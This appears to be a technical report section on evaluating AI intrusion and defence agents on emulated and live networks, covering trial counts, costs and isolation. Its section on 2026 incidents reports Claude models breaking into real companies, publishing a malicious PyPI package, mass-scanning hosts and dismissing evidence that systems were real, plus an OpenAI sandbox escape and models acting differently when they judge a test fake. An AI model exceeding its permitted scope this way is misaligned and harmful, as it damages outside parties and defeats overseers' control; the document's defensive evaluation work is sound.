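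### Cyberwheel: training in simulation, testing on FIREWHEEL

Oak Ridge built Cyberwheel to train agents that defend networks. According to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), its developers first tried to extend an existing simulator, CybORG, but found that it had no emulation environment and that its networks were hard to reconfigure. Cyberwheel's agents practise in a simulation because reinforcement learning needs so many practice attacks that running them all on virtual machines in real time would take too long.

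The slides for *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) describe the design. The simulated attacker is a program with a fixed sequence of phases, from scanning to damaging a server. The defender can set up decoy computers to attract the attacker, and can disconnect or restore real ones. It sees the attacker indirectly, through alerts from simulated detectors, which miss some events and raise false alarms over others.

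Every action carries an immediate penalty and a recurring one. Suppose the defender loses 5 points for setting up a decoy and 1 point for each step it runs, but earns 100 points when the attacker strikes a decoy instead of a server. Over 20 steps the penalties total 25 points, so the decoy is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of diverting the attacker by more than 25 percentage points. The designer's choice of points therefore shapes the agent's behaviour, and an agent that scores well may still poorly defend a company with different priorities.

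Three pieces of software connect Cyberwheel to FIREWHEEL. One converts the description of the simulated network into a FIREWHEEL experiment. Another turns the agents' choices into commands on the virtual machines. The third converts the machines' logs into a list of numbers in the format the defender received in training. An error in any of them could make a good agent look bad. Even without such errors, a new decoy takes time to start on an emulated network, while the attacker keeps moving.

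In 2024, Oesch and colleagues listed moving trained agents to the emulator as future work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *FY 2025 Completed Projects Report* (2026) states that the project has since done this using a modified version of FIREWHEEL. The agents could also place decoys on network layouts not included in their training. In the laboratory's example, the attacker struck a decoy instead of the real server.

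The laboratory doesn't give success rates for either environment, so nobody outside the project can tell how much performance changed between the simulation and FIREWHEEL. It also doesn't give the number of runs or the size of the emulated network, though it says FIREWHEEL can create networks of more than 100,000 virtual nodes. The result shows that the connection works, but not how well the agent defends.

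Few other groups have taken this step. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses Cyberwheel only as a simulator, with five hosts. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) models an emulated network but tests its agents only in simulation, on the grounds that a proper test on the emulation would be a major project with little precedent. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) is an exception. It trains defenders in a simulator and then tests them on virtual machines alongside attackers and harmless users.

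### How much an agent loses when it moves

*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) provides some of the missing numbers, though for attackers and mainly between simulators. The team trained attacking agents in Cyberwheel and moved them, without retraining, to another simulator, NetSecGame. The two simulators represent similar attacks but describe hosts and actions differently, so the team tried three ways of translating between them. Each agent had 25 steps to win, and the team ran 1,500 attempts.

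| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2% |
| No real translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written translation | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-written translation and a learned adjustment | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The agent with the hand-written translation almost always won in Cyberwheel, its original environment, but lost more than half the time in NetSecGame. Its performance dropped even though both environments were abstract models without the delays and faults of real machines.

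The learned adjustment shrank the gap between the agent's win rates in Cyberwheel and NetSecGame from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, which Saika and colleagues present as an improvement. The gap shrank because the agent did worse in Cyberwheel, and it also won slightly less often in NetSecGame. The adjustment was far more useful in a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, where the agent won all 20 attempts with it and none without it.

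The team also compared transferred agents with locally trained ones on emulated machines. Both groups chose their actions in similar proportions, with a divergence of 0.085, where 0 means identical. This similarity doesn't show that the transferred agents succeed, because the same actions can fail in a different order. Saika and colleagues leave the full emulation results to later work.

Language models avoid part of this problem because they can run the same commands on an emulated computer as on a real one. But they may still depend on features of the test network that real networks lack.

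### Incalmo on 40 emulated networks

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts. They generated 30 of the layouts with a program and designed the other ten by hand, basing some on published accounts of real attacks such as the 2017 Equifax breach. The networks ran on OpenStack, the cloud software that minimega's developers had rejected. The goal was to steal data in ten of the networks and to take full control of important hosts in the other 30.

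With Incalmo, the language model selects broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another host, instead of typing commands. Conventional programs carry out the tasks, and other programs record what the attacker has found so the model doesn't have to reread pages of output.

Incalmo, using Claude Sonnet 4, reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks. The best competing system, in which the same model issued its own commands, did so in three. Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes per network, and Singer and colleagues counted a network as passed if any trial succeeded. This rule is generous, because a system with a 20 percent chance of success in each trial would have a 67 percent chance of passing a network (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

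The success rate per trial is more informative, and the published results put it between about 75 and 88 percent. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks and in one to four trials on each of nine others, for a total of 149 to 176 successes in 200 trials. This rate is still high, but a trial counts as a success if Incalmo reaches just one target. Incalmo found every target in only nine networks. In some of the others, it missed targets because the model stopped after finding the first.

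Much of Incalmo's success came from the conventional programs. When the team replaced the broad tasks with 19 narrower ones, Incalmo failed with all ten models on all ten networks tested. Small models with the full toolkit did better than large models without it. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledges in a summary of an earlier version that the team built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind. The networks had no active defences, and the attacks relied on known vulnerabilities.

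Cost limited the study because a trial could require up to $15 in model fees. Testing nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks, five times each, would take 18,000 trials, which Singer and colleagues estimated would cost $270,000 and take 937 days. Running 100 networks at once would cut the time to fewer than ten days but would not reduce the fees. The team instead compared the two leading systems on all 40 networks and tested other combinations on only ten.

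### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses a few fixed networks to compare new models. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 hosts. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

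The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyses five runs per model, each with up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes). Counting milestones gives more information from so few runs than recording only success or failure, because an agent that fails near the end scores higher than one that never gets started.

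In results from May 2026, AISI reports that a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

In a long attack, small differences in skill produce large differences in completion rates. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 60 percent completion rate would mean passing each step about 98.4 percent of the time (0.984³² ≈ 0.6), and a 30 percent rate would mean about 96.3 percent. Real steps vary in difficulty, and agents can retry them, but the calculation shows why a slightly better model can finish twice as often. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models firmly, however. If they were equally good, a gap at least as large as six to three would occur about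 37 percent of the time.

Because the range stays the same, the institute can reuse it to test new models. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 well below the leading models on The Last Ones. This difference is easier to interpret than one between two studies that used different networks.

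AISI points out that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents are not penalized for triggering alerts. A noisy agent that scans everything can therefore score as well as a careful one, though on a real network a competent security team might stop it within the first few steps.

### ARTEMIS on a working university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a university's real computer science network, which has about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. The university gave permission for the test. The team paid ten professionals $2,000 each, gave them ordinary student accounts, and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. It gave the same scope to six existing AI set-ups and to ARTEMIS, its own system, in which a supervising model assigns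 work to several others.

Each vulnerability earned points for technical complexity and for severity:

score = Σ (complexity + severity weight)

The severity weight ran from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. Complexity combined the difficulty of finding the flaw with the difficulty of exploiting it. If participants confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, a fifth of the exploitation score was subtracted from their points instead of the full score being added. A flaw with a severity weight of 5, a detection score of 3 and an exploitation score of 5 would be worth 13 points if exploited (5 + 3 + 5) and 7 if only confirmed (5 + 3 − 1).

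The better of two ARTEMIS versions, which used a mixture of models, came second overall with 95.2 points, behind a professional who scored 111.4. The ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since this version would also have come second on severity alone and third on complexity or on the number of valid findings. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The other version, which used only GPT-5, also submitted 11 findings, of which six were valid. It still did better than half of the professionals.

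The paper's abstract compares a cost of $60 an hour for a professional with $18 for ARTEMIS, but the $18 version was the weaker of the two tested. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only model fees, and a member of the research team had to watch the agents the whole time, ready to stop them.

A score of zero can also reflect a model's safeguards instead of its ability. Claude Code and another system, MAPTA, found nothing because their models refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal. OpenAI's safeguards also kept Singer and colleagues from testing some of its newest models.

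Testing on a live network also showed differences between ARTEMIS and the professionals that might not appear on a small test range. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server when none of the professionals did. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page. The professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS reached the server from the command line.

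The network's defences were real, but the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore doesn't measure whether ARTEMIS could have avoided being caught. No one could repeat the test under the same conditions, because the university fixed every vulnerability before publication. Each version of ARTEMIS ran once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were too small for statistical tests.

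### Size, repetition and defence compared

| Test | Hosts | Repetition | Defence | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Not reported | Not reported | People improve it between attacks | Caldera, on a CISA testbed |
| Cyberwheel | Not reported | Not reported | AI agent that places decoys | FIREWHEEL |
| Incalmo | 22 to 50 in each of 40 networks | 5 trials per network | None | OpenStack |
| The Last Ones | About 20 | 10 attempts per model | None | AISI's own range |
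| ARTEMIS | About 8,000 | 1 run per version | Real, but staff let the tests through | Live network |

Only Cyberwheel uses one of Sandia's emulation tools, and its attacker follows fixed rules. ALOHA is also a national-laboratory tool, but it relies on Caldera. The three outside studies used no software from the laboratories, and networks of 20 to 50 hosts don't require it. Any cloud system can start that many machines, and minimega's ability to start thousands is useful mainly for running many copies of a small network.

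The university's network was at least 160 times larger than any of the emulated networks in the outside studies, but it would be small for FIREWHEEL, which has started 72,000 machines. Reproducing the university network's variety would be much harder than matching its size. Most of the vulnerabilities there were each found by only one or two participants, and the old server was a leftover that no designer would think to include. On a network of 8,000 nearly identical Linux machines, an agent that could break into one could probably break into most of the others.

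Incalmo's results allow a direct but rough comparison between emulated and live networks. It succeeded on 37 of 40 emulated networks, but when Lin and colleagues ran it on the university's network, it stalled while still exploring and found nothing. They attribute this to its rigid set of tasks. The comparison is rough because they used GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4, ran it only once and gave it a different goal. Even so, the result suggests that success rates on purpose-built networks don't reliably predict success on real ones. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their failures are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

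None of the five tests measured how often an AI intrusion agent succeeds against a defender trying to stop it. Cyberwheel and Incalmo each have half of what such a test needs, and FIREWHEEL could host both on one network. Lin and colleagues want to build runnable replicas of real environments so that researchers can repeat tests like theirs. A replica of the university's network, which would have to include the forgotten server, would let an agent attack the same 8,000 hosts many times, with the defences on in some runs and off in others.

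## What repeated trials of AI intrusion agents require

The attack studies in the previous section ran each agent between one and ten times on a given network. So few trials can show that a break-in is possible, but not how often the agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds in six of ten trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent.

### How many trials

To estimate a success rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95 percent confidence, a researcher needs about

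n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

trials. The number is largest when *p* is 0.5, where it comes to 97 trials for a margin of 10 percentage points and 385 for a margin of 5. Comparing two agents takes more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *p̄*, each agent needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

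For rates of 30 and 40 percent, this is 356 trials per agent. The table assumes that each trial lasts ten hours.

| Aim | Trials | One at a time | 20 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate near 50 percent, to within 10 points | 97 | 40 days | 50 hours |
| A rate near 50 percent, to within 5 points | 385 | 160 days | 8 days |
| Telling 30 percent from 40 percent | 712 | 297 days | 15 days |

Failures are informative too. If an agent fails in all 97 trials, its success rate on that network is probably below about 3 percent.

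These figures apply to a single network. An agent might succeed 80 percent of the time on half of all company networks and 20 percent of the time on the other half. With 97 trials, each on a different network, a researcher could estimate the overall rate of 50 percent to within 10 points. If the same 97 trials covered only ten networks, the margin would be about 20 points. If they all ran on one network, the estimate would be close to either 80 or 20 percent, and more trials on that network would not bring it closer to 50.

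### Servers and model fees

Twenty copies of a 50-host network make 1,000 virtual machines. At 4 GB each, they need 4,000 GB of memory, which would almost fill eight of the 512 GB servers that Floren and colleagues specify. A ninth would leave some room for the servers' own software, but none for unexpected load.

Ten servers would be better, because each could then hold two complete copies. A busy agent could then affect only one other trial, whereas it could slow parts of many trials if minimega's scheduler spread each copy across the cluster. If each server has 32 processor cores, each core would run about three virtual machines, slightly fewer than in the port-scan tests that showed no visible harm. RevRun, which runs one experiment per server, would need 20 servers.

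Model fees could easily exceed the cost of the computers. The two versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 and $59 an hour. At those rates, 97 ten-hour trials would cost about $17,000 or $57,000, and comparing two agents over 712 such trials would cost about $128,000 or $420,000. Prices vary between models and change often, so a token budget is a better basis for planning. If each trial uses 100 million tokens, the limit in the AI Security Institute's tests, 97 trials would cost $9,700 at an average price of $1 per million tokens, and the total would rise in proportion to the price.

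Some trials will also last longer than ten hours. Anthropic reports runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours in one set of cybersecurity tests from 2026. If each batch took 34 hours, five batches of 20 trials would take about a week.

### Isolation and the 2026 incidents

During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, and the company reported a fourth in September. All four happened in exercises built by an outside partner that required the model to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no Internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

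In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information it was looking for on a fictional company's machine, then discovered a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. When an internal research model could not reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally created an address conflict that cut off its target. It tried to abort the exercise, but the abort command didn't work, and it then broke into an outsider's machine.

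In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In a harsher assessment in September, it found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly to complete their task. But it also concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the Internet as planned.

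Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for anyone who tests its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The table compares the main practices with the four incidents. The last two checks in the table are not on Anthropic's list but are inferred from the incidents.

| Check | Likely effect in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Try to reach the Internet from inside before every evaluation | Would have revealed the open connection in all four |
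| Block every outside connection except the one to the model | Would have prevented all four |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Might have exposed the research model's unreachable target, but not the one that Opus 4.6 cut off during its run |
| State the permitted targets, and phrase limits as instructions | Would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which obeyed an explicit ban in later tests |
| Monitor traffic live and end any run that leaves its scope | Would have cut all four short, after the first outside contact |
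| Look up every invented company name | Would have caught the name that Opus 4.7 confused |
| Test the abort command | Would probably have let Opus 4.6 stop |

The first check is the cheapest and would have been enough. In minimega, an experimenter could run it on every guest that has the miniccc program:

```
tap
cc exec ping -c 3 8.8.8.8
shell sleep 15
cc responses all
```

The `tap` command lists any ports that connect the physical server to an emulated network. Sandia National Laboratories provides these ports so experimenters can reach their guests, but if the server forwards packets, a guest could use one to leave the emulated network. The next line tries to contact a public name server. Some firewalls block this kind of test packet but still allow web traffic, so a full check would also try to look up a name and download a page.

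A short pilot study cannot replace a check of the network's isolation. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, so an agent could easily complete 97 trials on a badly isolated network without anyone noticing the flaw.

Closing the Internet connection doesn't protect against an agent that breaks out. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic therefore recommends that, before the trials begin, testers ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and without Internet access.

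Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so the agent has to communicate with them over the Internet. The safest arrangement is to keep the agent's main program outside the emulation and send its commands to the attacking machine through miniccc's virtual serial cable, so that no emulated host needs a route to the Internet. An open-weight model could run entirely within the laboratory, but Floren and colleagues' standard servers have no graphics processors to run it on.

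### Identical starts and full resets

Copies of a network built from one minimega script start out almost identical, though the machines' hardware addresses are random unless the experimenter sets them. The agent also has to start each trial with the same model version, instructions, tools and token limit, and with no notes from earlier trials.

minimega's temporary disk files take care of most of the reset. To clear leftovers like those that Crussell's team found on the physical servers, researchers can restart the servers between batches. For 97 trials in five batches, that means four restarts.

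Opus 4.7's attacks show what can go wrong without a reset. In all four runs, the model attacked the same real company, and in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it found user accounts that other AI instances had probably created. In a trial, an agent might use such an account to get in or mistake it for part of the task, and its result would then depend on the agents that came before.

### Records, users and defenders

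A complete record needs both the network traffic, which minimega can capture, and the agent's log of its reasoning, commands and results. If the 50 hosts together average 5 megabits per second, a ten-hour trial produces about 22 GB, and 97 trials produce about 2.2 TB. Crussell and colleagues added an option to minimega that keeps only the packet headers, which saves space but loses the packets' contents. Because recording also slows the machines, every trial in a comparison should use the same recording settings.

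Researchers also need a list of every run, including failures. Anthropic's July review used an AI-assisted search that missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of Internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

To simulate ordinary user activity, an experimenter can install GHOSTS or a similar system on the guests and start every trial with the same mail and documents.

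The tools help less with defenders, because someone has to act on Snort's alarms. Watching every trial would take a person 970 hours, and running 20 copies in parallel would require 20 people at once. Over five batches, those people would also learn the agent's habits, making later trials harder for the agent.

An automatic defender avoids both problems. The simplest follows a fixed rule, such as disconnecting any computer that causes ten alarms, after a delay that represents the time an analyst would take. FIREWHEEL and minimega can both carry out such a rule, though researchers have to write it themselves. A trained agent like Cyberwheel's could respond more flexibly. To find out whether either kind of defender lowers an intruder's success rate from 40 to 30 percent, researchers would need 356 trials with it and 356 without.

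### Agents that act differently each time

Sandia's comparisons of emulated and physical networks used programs with a narrow range of behaviour, such as a web client or Nmap. An AI agent may act differently each time from the same starting point. The research model in the third incident stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. In July, Anthropic took this as tentative evidence that newer models respond better, but when it later reran the model from that moment, the model stopped in only about 5.5 percent of runs.

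The most direct way to validate an emulation for AI intrusion agents is to compare their success rates on emulated and physical copies of the same network. Detecting a difference between success rates of 30 and 40 percent would take 356 ten-hour trials on the physical copy, or 148 days, plus the time to restore its 50 computers after each trial. Detecting a difference between 50 and 75 percent would take only 58 trials, or 24 days plus restoration time. Researchers could therefore rule out a large error in the emulation, but probably not a moderate one.

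### Agents that recognize a test

An emulation could copy every packet correctly and still give misleading results if the agent realizes that the network is a test. Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. The margins of error were 6 to 8 points, so the newer models were clearly less harmful than Mythos 5, but the difference between those two is too small to rank them.

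In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Because the exercises really were simulated, the results partly measure how convincing the simulations were. A model that knows it is under evaluation might instead behave better than usual, so a success rate from an unconvincing network could be too high or too low.

Besides traces of the emulation software, such as miniccc, an agent might notice that all the machines in a newly reset network started at the same time. The early version of Opus 4.6 noticed that a group of machines had the same start time and concluded that they were probably part of the exercise. An experimenter could start the machines at different times over several days, save their state and begin each trial from that saved state, but would have to correct the clocks.

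Removing clues that a network is emulated may not be enough, because models also mistake real systems for staged ones. When real computers showed the year as 2026, Mythos 5 took the date as proof that someone had staged them.

What the network says about permission may have a larger effect than how real it looks. Anthropic reran parts of Opus 4.7's attack with small changes to the evidence:

| Change | Runs that engaged with the real company |
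|---|---|
| None | 69 percent |
| A record showing that the company's domain was years old | 67 percent |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23 percent |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0 percent |

Many companies put such notices on their login pages. An emulation that leaves them out could overstate how often an agent breaks in, even if its ports, passwords and timing are correct. Researchers could include the notice in half the trials and compare how often the agent breaks in with and without it.

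For most of these tests, Anthropic sampled only the model's next step after a change, because the original systems were no longer available to respond. Anthropic notes that a proper assessment would require running the model in a similar environment from the start. An emulation can provide that environment. If researchers saved copies of the network and the agent's conversation, they could return to a decisive moment, change one piece of evidence and let the attack continue.

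### Load and timing

Overloaded servers delayed Snort's alarms in the SECURE tests, and a late alarm gives an intruder more time. Thorpe and colleagues set limits on server load that suited one scripted attack at a time. An AI agent may read files in one trial and crack passwords in the next, so a single limit is unlikely to suit both.

Thorpe and colleagues discuss Brandon Heller's "network invariants" as a possible alternative. These are properties that should hold in any correctly timed emulation, whatever the experiment. For example, a packet should never cross a link faster than the link's set speed allows. A researcher could check these properties in every trial's packet recordings without first deciding what a normal attack looks like. Measuring the servers too often can slow them. Thorpe's team saw no sign of a disturbance when it took readings every 5 or 10 seconds, but another group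 found one when it took at least ten readings a second.

The speed of the AI model also affects detection. Suppose an agent tries closed ports one at a time, and Snort raises an alarm after five refusals in 60 seconds. If the model takes 10 seconds to choose each command, the agent sets off the alarm within a minute, but if the model's servers are busy and each choice takes 20 seconds, the alarm never goes off. Measurements from the emulation's servers would not show this delay, so the agent's log should include the time of every request to the model and every reply.

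### What larger networks would add

The ten servers in the example could instead hold one network of 1,000 hosts, but with one copy, 97 trials would take 40 days instead of 50 hours. A network of 8,000 hosts, like the university network in the ARTEMIS study, would need about 63 servers for one copy and 1,250 for 20 copies.

A larger network is justified if the question depends on size. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets would have run out of computers to scan almost immediately on a network of 50. On a large network, researchers can test whether an agent finds a few valuable machines among thousands, and whether defenders notice the agent amid the false alarms that thousands of users generate. They can also measure how far an attack spreads before someone stops it.

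Testing an agent on 20 different networks of 50 hosts would use the same amount of memory as testing it on one network of 1,000, and would give a better estimate of how often it succeeds against companies in general.

### The case for cloud-based ranges

A team without a cluster could run most of this design on virtual machines rented from a commercial cloud. The 97 trials use 48,500 machine-hours, which would cost about $2,400 at an assumed five cents an hour for a 4 GB machine. That is far less than the model fees. The team would pay only for the days it used, and could finish in ten hours by running all 97 trials at once. Many companies also keep their own systems in a cloud, so a cloud range may represent their networks more realistically.

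A rented machine also shares hardware with other customers, whose load the researcher can't see or control. Isolation takes more care because commercial clouds are built to connect computers to the Internet, and a single wrong setting can open a connection. Sandia's KANE cluster avoided this risk because it had no Internet connection.

Sandia's tools have clearer advantages for attacks on the network itself and on industrial equipment. An intruder on a local network can forge addresses to intercept other computers' traffic, as students do in the nuclear plant course. Commercial clouds generally block forged addresses, but minimega's virtual switches can carry them. SCEPTRE can add a simulated power grid, and Staghorn can freeze an attack partway through. A team that only wants to know how often an agent can steal a file from a 50-computer office needs none of these features, and would do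 better to spend its time making the offices different from one another.
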